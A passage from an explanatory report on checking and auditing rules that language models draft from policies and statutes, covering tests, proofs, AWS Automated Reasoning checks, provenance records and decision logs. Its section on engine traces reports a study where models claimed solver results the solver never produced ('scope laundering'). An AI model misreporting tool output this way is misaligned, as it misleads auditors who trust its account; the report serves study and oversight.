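On the independently written programs, the model's confirmed failure rate was 32%. Counting the translations that the tool could not verify as failures raises the rate to 57%, but some of those may be correct. The model made no errors on the generated programs, which contained only simple arithmetic and branching. A team that tests a model only on examples the team generates could therefore become far too confident in the model. Of the 38 confirmed errors, 21 involved starting values or counters, 10 involved conditions, and 7 involved arithmetic or data types.

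These figures do not show that Blain's tool translates better than the model. Blain selected the 586 programs because the tool had already proved its own translations of them, so its score on that set was bound to be perfect. The model is also no longer current.

A proof of equivalence does not always match what a program does when it runs. In August 2026, Blain ran 49 independently written programs, all with proofs of equivalence, on a real COBOL system, and the results differed from the proofs in 24 cases. The main cause was that COBOL cuts a number to fit its field, so a two-digit field that receives 105 stores 05. The solver's version of the program had no such limit. In 13 of the 49, the proof matched COBOL but the finished Python file did not, because running the file called an empty function. Blain has not repeated this comparison on the current version of the tool.

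The tool also handles little real business software. Blain tried it on 75 programs from two sample business applications, one from Amazon and one from IBM. It could not model any whole program, and it could model only one of their 712 paragraphs, the named blocks that make up a COBOL program. Typical checks take a few milliseconds, so most of the effort goes into building an accurate model of the old language. Blain has a financial interest in the tool, which makes these unflattering results more credible. They are a good reason to run the old and new programs side by side even after a successful proof.

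Equivalence also preserves the old program's mistakes. A perfect translation of the Robodebt software would still have averaged people's incomes.

### Replaying past cases

An organisation whose staff used to decide cases by hand has no old program, but it may have records of their decisions. It can replay those cases by running the draft rule on the stored facts and listing every case where the result differs from the recorded decision. Replay can expose rare faults because it can cover many cases. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a file of 10,000 past cases will contain ten examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.005%. The NOMOS team found its reversed rule about overdue bills by replaying recorded conversations.

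Someone still has to read the list of changed results. If a reform is meant to change 800 results, a reviewer can easily overlook ten wrong ones. Grouping the changes by the provision that caused them helps, because the reviewer can then look at a few from each group.

A language model may be able to help review rule changes. Handschuh and colleagues gave a small open model 20 rule changes, each with a written reason and a list of the decisions it changed. Half the lists contained one decision that contradicted the reason. The model reviewed each change three times. It found the contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews, and it made no remark in 29 of the 30 reviews of changes without one. The changes were short and the contradictions obvious, so longer lists may be much harder. In their design, a remark from the model prompts a person to review the change and never alters the rule itself.

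When a draft rule and a past decision differ, either could be wrong. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a phone company's customer-service policy, taken from a public benchmark, into checks on an AI agent. The agent scored 32% on the benchmark's tasks without the checks and 42% with them. The team then studied a few recorded runs and added rules for recurring failures, which raised the score to 71%. They found, for example, that the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most 2GB", while the tasks required exactly 2GB.

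The higher score therefore came partly from matching the benchmark's requirements where they were stricter than the policy. Offices also have unwritten habits, so if replay shows that staff have always given 2GB, the company still has to decide whether to follow that habit or the written policy.

Replay cannot test a situation that has never come up, such as a claim under a new benefit. It also needs the original facts, and old files may lack a detail that the new rule uses. If past decisions contain a legal error, a rule that repeats the error will give the same results, so replay will not detect it.

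### Tests that do not need the right answer

Sometimes nobody knows the correct result for a case, but everybody knows how the result should respond to a change. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example:

- Reporting a burst pipe one day earlier should never turn an accepted claim into a refused one.
- Listing a family's children in a different order should not change its benefit.
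- Changing the age of a pilot with 1,000 flight hours should not affect the result.

The last test exposes the faulty spacecraft rule, which accepts a 62-year-old veteran but rejects an otherwise identical 25-year-old. The bias test that changes only a person's gender works the same way. Software can run such tests on thousands of invented cases without anyone working out the correct answers, so the main work is writing the relations.

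The first test would not have caught the burst-pipe fault. The limit of "fewer than 60 days" is off by one day, but reporting earlier still never hurts the customer, so the rule passes. A single expert case on day 60 would find the error, even though thousands of these tests would miss it.

A relation can also be false. The US earned income tax credit, for example, rises with earnings at first, so a test based on the plausible assumption that earning more never increases a means-tested payment would reject correct code. Somebody therefore has to check each relation against the law, as they would a rule.

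### Proving a rule against a specification

A proof can cover every case at once. Bhat and colleagues used Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical proofs about programs. For each policy rule, a model wrote a formal specification, code to enforce the rule, and a proof that the code agrees with the specification in every case. If Lean rejected any part, the model tried again. The person in charge had to check only the specification.

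On the phone company's 114 tasks, the agent scored 83.8% with the Lean checks and 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated by hand. Each task ran four times, so the gap is about 18 of 456 runs. The result is encouraging for an automatic process, but it measures the agent's performance, and an agent can score well under an unfaithful rule if few tasks depend on the faulty part.

Proofs save the most work when the specification is much shorter than the code. The specification of the receipt rule would be that a claim needs a receipt exactly when its amount is above 500 francs. That is the rule itself, so proving that the two agree achieves almost nothing. A tax calculation of several hundred lines is a better candidate, because a person can read a one-line requirement, such as "the credit never exceeds the tax due", and use Lean to prove that the code satisfies it.

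The specification can also contain the mistake. A model that misreads "within 60 days" may write "fewer than 60 days" in both the specification and the code, and the proof will succeed. A contradictory specification is worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Bhat and colleagues therefore ask the human reviewer to confirm that the specification matches the policy and contains no conflicting rules. Static checks can confirm that no rules conflict.

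### A commercial example from Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a product that combines several of these methods. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the product compares a chatbot's answers with rules extracted from a company's documents. The product reports problems but does not block answers or decide cases. Writing and checking its rules is still much the same work as for a rule engine.

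AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a process in which a customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters and a language model turns it into rules and variables. The reviewer then has two reports to consult. One of them, the quality report, uses static checks to flag contradictions, variables that no rule uses, and statements without a condition, such as "the employee is eligible", which would make it logically impossible for anyone to be ineligible.

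The fidelity report compares the rules with the document by splitting the document into numbered statements and linking each rule to the statements that support it. It also gives two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much of the document the rules cover and one for how accurately they represent it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the report is meant for subject experts who don't read formal logic. The list of statements with no rule attached may be its most useful feature, because it helps the reviewer find missing rules. The scores are harder to use, since AWS does not report how often a rule with a high score is wrong.

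The customer then tests the rules in two ways. According to AWS's testing guide, generated scenarios test the rules themselves, while question-and-answer tests also cover a model's translation of plain English into logic. In late 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced that the product could also generate the question-and-answer tests, using the same document as the rules. This saves time, but a model that misreads a clause when writing the rule may misread it again when writing the test. In early 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links that let a reviewer compare each rule with the source text.

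AWS's own guide shows why the comparison needs care. As an example of clear wording, it gives a sentence that grants parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. Further down the same page is a sample rule:

`if full-time and months of service > 12, then eligible`

An employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the sentence but not under the rule. A hurried reviewer could easily accept the rule as a match for the sentence, although AWS does not present it as a translation.

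Another limitation of the sample rule is that it makes some employees eligible without making anyone else ineligible. Suppose a chatbot tells a full-time employee with nine months' service that she qualifies. The rule alone does not contradict this answer, so the product would return "satisfiable" (the answer could be true or false) instead of "invalid". To make her ineligible, somebody has to add that employees are eligible only if they meet the condition.

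AWS acknowledges that documents with nested conditions may not convert cleanly, which is a serious limitation for statutes with chains of exceptions. It suggests having a strong language model rewrite difficult documents as if-then rules before uploading them, and checking the rewrite against the original. The source then goes through two model translations before it becomes the final rule. The product works only in English, can time out on complicated arithmetic, and charges for each answer it checks.

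### What human reviewers catch

All these methods rely on people to supply expected answers, confirm relations or approve specifications. People also review finished rules directly. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that functional bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing, are among the most common kinds, and concludes that some faults that depend on specialist knowledge still need human attention. But there is little evidence on how many faults people find this way. In the one detailed case so far, Wiles accepted three faulty translations out of four.

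Experiments suggest that model reviewers can miss faults that take knowledge of the business to recognize. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years at the turn of a century, Claude found all five on every run. When the bugs required knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense and probably holds for people too, since no reviewer can tell that a limit of 60 days should be 90 without knowing the policy. Reviewers therefore need the source text beside the rule and enough time to read both.

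An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting faults. Suppose it hides 20 in a set of draft rules. The reviewers find 14 of them, which is 70%, as well as seven real faults. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the total number of real faults is roughly:

`7 × 20 / 14 = 10`

About three would then remain. This estimate is rough, because with 20 planted faults the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too optimistic. The planted faults should include silent errors, such as a dropped exception or "fewer than" in place of "within". The team must remove all the planted faults before the rules go into use.

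It makes sense to run the static checks first, so that experts don't spend hours on a rule that can never apply. Expert cases come next for almost any rule, because they are the most direct test of what the source requires. The other methods depend on what the organisation has, such as an old program, a file of past cases or a short specification. The table shows which faults each method can find.

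| Method | Contradictory or unreachable rules | Missing exception | Wrong limit or date | Misreading of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | Yes | Only if it leaves a gap or contradiction | Only if it leaves a gap or contradiction | No |
| Expert cases | Only if a case is affected | Yes, if a case targets it | Yes, if a case falls on the limit | Yes, unless the expert shares it |
| Comparison with an old program | Only if results change | Yes, if the old program has the exception | Yes, if the old program is right | Yes, if the old program is right |
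| Replay of past cases | Only if results change | Yes, if a past case needed it | Yes, if a past case was close enough | Yes, unless past decisions share it |
| Metamorphic tests | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Proof against a specification | In the code, but not in the specification | Yes, if the specification has the exception | Yes, if the specification is right | Yes, if the specification is right |
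| Review by a language model | Contradictions usually, unreachable rules often missed | Unreliable | Unreliable without the source | Depends on its knowledge of the subject |
| Human review | Difficult in a large set | Yes, if the reviewer checks each clause | Yes, if the reviewer checks each number | Yes, unless the reviewer shares it |

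## What must be recorded so that a rule and its decisions can be audited later?

Some faulty rules pass every check before release, so an organisation also needs a way to find out later what went wrong and whom it affected. This requires a provenance record of how each rule came about, from source text to approval, and a decision log of each case the engine decides. Linked together, they form an audit trail that an auditor can follow from a refusal letter back to the clause that supposedly justifies it. Solozobov's scoring of four kinds of system suggests that rule engines supply most of a decision log without extra work. However, no engine creates a provenance record by itself, so somebody has to set one up before drafting starts.

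### One refused claim in both records

Suppose the burst-pipe customer discovered the damage on 12 March 2026 and reported it on 11 May, 60 days later. The first table is the insurer's provenance record for the rule used to refuse her claim, and the second is the log entry for the refusal. All details are invented. The hashes, shortened here, are codes that software computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code.

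| Provenance record | Rule WD-17, version 3 |
|---|---|
| Source text | Home insurance policy, 2026 edition, clause 4.2: "You must report water damage within 60 days of discovering it." Hash of the document: `51b0…c3` |
| Model and settings | ExampleModel 4, version 2025-10-15, temperature 0, run on 4 November 2025 at 10:42 |
| Prompt and context | Full text of the instructions; clause 4.2; the permitted facts, including `days_to_report` (report date minus discovery date) |
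| Raw output | `ReportedInTime(claim) if days_to_report(claim) < 60`, citing clause 4.2 |
| Checks and results | Syntax, static checks and citation: passed. Six test cases by R. Keller, with reports on days 1, 30, 59, 61, 90 and 200: all passed |
| Human edits | None |
| Adopter and reasons | M. Osei, head of claims, 18 November 2025: "Matches clause 4.2. All tests passed." |
| Adopted rule | Hash `9c41…e7`; applies to damage discovered from 1 January 2026 |

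| Decision log | Claim 118204 |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 14 May 2026, 09:12 |
| Inputs | Cause: burst pipe. Discovered: 12 March 2026. Reported: 11 May 2026. Source: the customer's online form |
| Calculated value | `days_to_report` = 60 |
| Versions | Rule WD-17, version 3, hash `9c41…e7`; rule WD-01, version 5, hash `e02a…14`; engine 8.2 |
| Rules applied | WD-17: 60 < 60 is false, so the report was not in time. WD-01: refuse a claim that was not reported in time |
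| Result | Refused under clause 4.2 |
| Override | None |
| Previous entry | Hash `77d3…0b` |

When the customer complains, an auditor looks up her claim and finds that she failed WD-17 because 60 is not less than 60. The rule's hash is the same in both records, so the engine ran the text that Osei approved. The provenance record leads to clause 4.2, which uses the word "within". Day 60 is within 60 days, so the refusal was wrong. The auditor can also see that the "less than" sign was already in the model's raw output, that nobody edited it, and that Keller tested days 59 and 61 but not day 60.

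Every field in both records is complete, but the rule is still wrong. An auditor who checked only that the fields were filled in would have passed it. Someone still has to read the clause to catch the error, although the audit trail saves them from searching for it.

The auditor needs the definition of `days_to_report` because it can decide a dispute. If the insurer counted the day of discovery as day 1, the customer would have reported on day 61, and even a correct rule would have refused her. In a mixed design, where a model reads documents while the system runs, the recorded inputs should also include the document, the words the model quoted from it and the model's full answer. Handschuh and colleagues require such a system to distinguish four outcomes: a failed call to the model, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement, and a fact the rules cannot establish. If the software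 stored all four as "no", a customer whose file never loaded would look like a customer who failed a condition.

### Why the model's raw output has to be kept

Running the same prompt again on the same model often produces different text, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks the highest-scoring token. An audit record therefore needs more than the prompt and the model's name.

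Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the software adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the token scores. When the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one comes first, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

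The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab switched to calculation routines that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, its best version of these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. An organisation that runs its own model could easily accept that delay when drafting rules, but customers of a hosted model usually can't choose which routines it uses. Fixing the random seed doesn't help. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens.

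Even rare changes add up over a long text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small open model's choices when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were near ties. If every token has the same independent chance q of changing, a draft of n tokens comes out different with probability:

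`1 − (1 − q)^n`

For a draft of 300 tokens, this is about 43%. A team that reproduces the output of one prompt can't assume that its other prompts will reproduce too. A version of the same model gave identical scores at every batch size tested with texts of 512 tokens, but only in batches of 32 with texts of 384 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained models to choose more decisively, which cut the share of maths answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1% but made the answers slightly less accurate.

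The model may also change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone. The answers that Simpson and colleagues collected in April 2026 had shifted since March under the same model names. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers track such changes. The code belongs in the provenance record, although it can only show that something has changed and can't restore the old version.

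If the insurer had not kept the raw output, nobody could tell whether the model wrote "<" or an employee changed "≤" to "<" while tidying the draft. An employee's mistake may affect only this rule, but a mistake by the model casts doubt on every other rule from the same model and prompt.

### Why the engine has to write the trace

The log's "rules applied" field is a trace, a step-by-step account of how the engine reached its result. A language model could write a similar account in smoother English, but that account might describe a calculation that never took place.

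*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each of five models translated a clause and a statement about it into logic, to determine whether the statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. In one condition, the team ran a solver on the formulas. In the other, it told the same model to run the solver and report the result. The models often reported a result that the solver did not give when the team ran it, which the team calls "scope laundering". This occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded.

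These rates probably understate the problem, because they don't count correct guesses of the solver's result. None of the five is a leading model today, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that all five did it.

The made-up results were also more accurate than the real ones. For all five models, the reported answers matched the team's own labels more often than the solver's answers did (83.0% versus 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). The solver used only what was in the formulas, which often left out an assumption that a reader would make. The models seem to have filled these gaps from their general understanding of contracts. This can improve an answer, but it makes the record misleading, because an auditor who trusted the model's account would believe that the formulas supported the conclusion and would never find the missing assumption.

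A model can still put the engine's trace into plain words for a customer, as long as the log keeps the original trace. Handschuh and colleagues have software check that the model's letter contains the engine's decision word. They warn that a letter with the wrong decision can easily pass this check, because "not admitted" contains "admitted", and suggest also asking the model for the decision in a separate field.

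An engine's trace can also be incomplete if other software changes the engine's inputs. Handschuh and colleagues found an example in a system that a team had built for a hackathon. A model judged people's answers, and a function outside the rule engine rewrote some of its verdicts before the rules were applied. The function changed "yes" to "no" if an answer looked vague, changed "unclear" to either "yes" or "no", and recorded "yes" if the model could not be reached. The trace accurately recorded what the engine did, but it left out the step that decided the case. Any such correction should therefore be a rule in the engine, so that the trace includes it.

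### What an outsider can verify in three real designs

In the Aethis system, software looks up every label the model cited while drafting, such as `BNA1981#Schedule1/P1.1` for a paragraph of the British Nationality Act, and stores the document, the section and a direct quotation. When the engine decides a case, it includes these citations for every condition that contributed to the result. A solicitor can look up the quoted section on the government's legislation website and compare it with the rule.

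When the model cites nothing or cites a passage that doesn't exist, the software picks the passage whose meaning seems closest to the rule. Simpson and colleagues admit that this may attach a rule to "a closely related but incorrect clause". Suppose the burst-pipe policy has a second clause, 6.2, with the same 60-day limit for damage to furniture. If the software attaches WD-17 to clause 6.2, the rule will look properly sourced. But if the insurer later amends clause 4.2 and searches for the rules that cite it, it won't find WD-17. The provenance record should therefore mark each citation as either the model's own or a similarity match, so that a person can check the matches.

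Even a correct citation only tells the reader where to look. WD-17 cites the right clause and gets it wrong.

Outsiders can check the firm's published test scenarios and results, but not how it decides that a draft is good enough, because the thresholds and scoring criteria are confidential. Simpson and colleagues describe the drafting stage as "replayable". Anyone with access can rerun the tests on the stored rules, but it is doubtful that the drafting itself can be replayed, given how hosted models behave.

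The software for FrameX, the rule language from St. Gallen, stores every model answer as a dated receipt, with a record of which model gave it and the messages sent to that model. When a program repeats a request, it gets the stored answer unless someone asks for a new one. A reviewer can therefore repeat a whole run, including the drafting of the expenses rule, without access to the model. Handschuh and colleagues have published an early version of the engine and the full text of their programs, so outsiders can do this with the recorded examples.

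A replay of this kind confirms that the stored answers lead to the stored conclusions, but not that the model gave those answers, because someone with access to the files could have edited them. A receipt can also contain a "decorative check", Handschuh and colleagues' term for a check that had no effect, such as a note that a quotation was missing from the document when no rule used the note. An auditor therefore has to establish whether each check took place and which rule used its result.

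The third design keeps detailed records, but outsiders can see very little of them. *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (Paukstys, 2026) describes how the company Komori Care collected candidate rules for a bedside monitor meant to detect events such as seizures without touching the patient. Four commercial models read the documentation of 68 public collections of physiological recordings and proposed 695 rules. Removing duplicates and merging similar rules left 436. Of these, 94 met two fixed requirements: the monitor must have the right sensor, and the rule must not need several nights of data about the individual patient.

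The company logs something at each stage.

| Stage | What the company logs |
|---|---|
| Choosing the data collections | Hash of the list, licence notes, types of sensor |
| Running the models | Prompt identifier, date, model version if the provider reveals it, hash of the output |
| Merging the rules | Versions of the vocabulary and the merging software, report on implausible thresholds |
| Applying the requirements | Version of the classifier, log of its decisions, results of automatic checks |
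| Human review | Version of the criteria, time, category of reason |

The rules, thresholds, prompts and reviewers' reasons are trade secrets. Outsiders get the totals, a description of the process and a redacted "audit card" for one data collection, which contains hashes and counts. If the company later disclosed a file to a court, the hash would show whether it was the file originally recorded. But outsiders cannot check any rule against its source, which matters because the process produced faults. The company's own checks flagged 51 implausible thresholds, and Paukstys lists invented citations among the problems. A spot check by an AI system found that about half of 50 retained rules needed a preliminary test or a clearer classification.

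Paukstys claims only that the rules have auditable provenance and says they are not a validated detector. "Auditable" is fair if it means that an auditor with full access could follow the process. Everyone else has the hashes but must trust that the records behind them exist.

### Tools for linking and sealing the records

Most of the necessary tools already exist. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, published a vocabulary called PROV in 2013 for describing where things come from. It distinguishes entities (such as a clause or a rule), activities (such as a drafting run) and agents (people, organisations or software). Standard relations connect them. The history of WD-17 would include:

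`adopted rule wasDerivedFrom raw output`

`raw output wasGeneratedBy drafting run`

`drafting run used clause 4.2`

`adopted rule wasAttributedTo M. Osei`

A shared vocabulary lets an auditor's software follow these links in records from different suppliers. But "derived from" means only that one thing was made from another, so it also holds for a rule that misrepresents its source.

Anyone could type such statements into a file afterwards. A signed attestation is harder to fake because a person or service uses a secret key to sign a statement about a particular file. In-toto, an open framework for software development, has each step produce a signed list of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust such statements about how a program was built. For a rule, an attestation could tie the compiled formula in the engine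 to the text that the adopter approved, which would expose a swap between approval and use. It would not reveal who wrote the text. The documentation of agentdiff, a small tool that signs records of authorship, describes the same limit in SLSA.

Programmers have started to record authorship separately. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the maker of an AI code editor, marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A record can also include the model's identifier, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a hash of the lines. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams that need to trace changes.

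The standard alone is too loose for auditing rules. Recording the model and the conversation is optional, so a record that only attributes lines 1 to 50 to "AI" is valid. The published example links to a conversation on the supplier's server, where the supplier could delete it. The example also uses a hash designed for speed, which can be used to track code that moves within a file but can't protect against deliberate tampering. Git AI, a tool that records the model and prompt behind each line, keeps its attributions in the same repository as the code, which is safer.

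Linux developers have argued about whether such details are worth keeping. The kernel project used to ask contributors to name the AI tool and model version in a tag on each change. In July 2026, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed dropping the names, arguing that they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled that the names were meant to help the project find affected changes if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model proved prone to certain security flaws. He would not guess whether they would ever prove useful for either purpose. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The current policy, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM". It also forbids AI tools from signing off on a change, so a person has to take full responsibility for it.

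An insurer has a stronger reason than the kernel project to keep the names of the models, because it may have to find every rule that a faulty model drafted. Its records are also internal, so naming a model in them does not advertise it.

Decision logs need protection against later changes too. In a hash chain, every entry includes the hash of the one before it, as in the last line of the log entry for claim 118204. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is:

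`h_n = H(entry_n, h_(n−1))`

If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every entry after it. But an insurer that controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute the later hashes. If it sends the latest hash to an outside party each day, it can't rewrite anything before that day without contradicting the outside copy. The chain doesn't protect against a false entry made on the day itself, or against a decision that nobody logged. Special hardware can help with false entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification for hardware-attested records of an AI agent's activity.

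Some organisations cannot publish their rules at all, for instance because fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, explain how such an organisation can still prove that it applied one fixed rule to everyone. It starts with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before deciding any cases, the organisation picks a long random key k and publishes a code c computed from its rule r:

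`c = H(r, k)`

Nobody can work out the rule from c, and the organisation can't later find a different rule that fits c. The key is necessary because many rules are easy to guess. Without it, a competitor could hash "fewer than 1 day", "fewer than 2 days" and so on, and would discover the insurer's limit on the 60th attempt.

With each decision, the organisation then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the organisation knows a rule r and a key k that match c, and that for this customer's facts x and result y:

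`E(r, x) = y`

The customer can check the proof without seeing the rule, and a court can later order the organisation to reveal it. The method guarantees what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the rule was fixed in advance and applied to everyone alike. The burst-pipe refusal would pass, because the insurer did apply its rule. A customer who can't see the rule can't tell that it contradicts her policy, so someone with access still has to compare the two.

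### Correcting past decisions

Once the insurer has found the fault in WD-17, it replaces "<" with "≤" and reruns the stored cases to see which results change. Suppose it decided 20,000 claims under version 3, and the rerun changes 52 refusals into acceptances. In three of those cases, the log contains an override because a claims handler had already paid the customer, so the insurer has 49 people to contact and pay. The rerun has to use the complete set of rules because some customers who reported on day 60 may also have failed another condition. The insurer will still refuse any who did, but it should write to them too because it gave them a wrong reason in the original letter.

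The log has no entry for people who never made a claim because the website or a call-centre employee told them that day 60 was too late. To reach them, the insurer would have to search its call records or publish a notice.

If the faulty rule was too generous, the same rerun lists the people who were overpaid. It doesn't establish whether the organisation may legally demand the money back. Robodebt went wrong by turning a calculated list of supposed overpayments into demands for repayment. A person should review each case before the organisation sends any letters.

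Corrections should be new entries that refer to the old ones. If the insurer changed "refused" to "accepted" in the log, nobody could later show that the customer had waited for her money, or claim interest on her behalf.

Because the source text can change, the provenance record must include both the period to which each rule version applies and the time at which the engine started using it. Suppose the insurer extends the limit to 90 days for damage discovered from 1 January 2027. A customer who discovers damage in December 2026 and reports it in February 2027 still falls under the 60-day limit, so the engine has to pick the rule version by the date of discovery. The engine may start using a version after its period has begun, either because a legislature changed the law retroactively or because nobody updated the software, as happened with Australian job seekers after 2022. If both dates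 are on record, an agency can list every decision it made during the delay. As soon as an amendment passes, it can also find the rules it needs to change, because every rule cites its source clause.

An organisation may also redraft a rule whose source text has not changed, perhaps with a better model. In the Aethis system, a redraft creates a new version that has to pass the old test cases again, and the system keeps the previous version unchanged. Simpson and colleagues leave open whether a changed model could write a wrong rule that passes all the tests. Rerunning past cases under both versions would catch some of these errors, since any difference in the results needs an explanation when the law is the same. The organisation also has to keep the old version of the engine working, because a change in rounding, for example, could make an old rule give a different answer.

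### Privacy and secrecy

A decision log detailed enough for an audit contains people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Privacy law may require the organisation to delete some of this, but deletion damages the evidence. FrameX includes a tool that removes every stored model answer containing text that must be deleted. Afterwards, nobody can replay the affected runs from the stored answers.

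Hash chains make deletion harder still, because removing an entry breaks the chain. A common solution is to keep the personal data in a separate file and put only a commitment in the chain, made from the data and a random key. The organisation can then delete the data by destroying the file and the key, and the chain stays intact. A plain hash of the data would not be safe, because a computer could find someone's birth date in a moment by hashing all of the about 36,500 dates in a century.

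Provenance records are less sensitive, provided that drafters don't paste real cases into their prompts. Their main drawback is that they can discourage candour. An adopter who expects a court to read the reasons for an approval may write as little as possible, such as "Matches clause 4.2. All tests passed." Giving the full record to auditors and regulators, and only the rule and its clause to the public, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a court can usually order disclosure.

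The organisation must also decide how long to keep these records. Deleting the log early protects privacy and saves money, but it can leave the people affected by a decision without evidence, like those who had to answer Robodebt demands without their old payslips. An insurer should keep a claim's log entry, and the version of the rule that decided it, for at least as long as the customer can take the claim to court.
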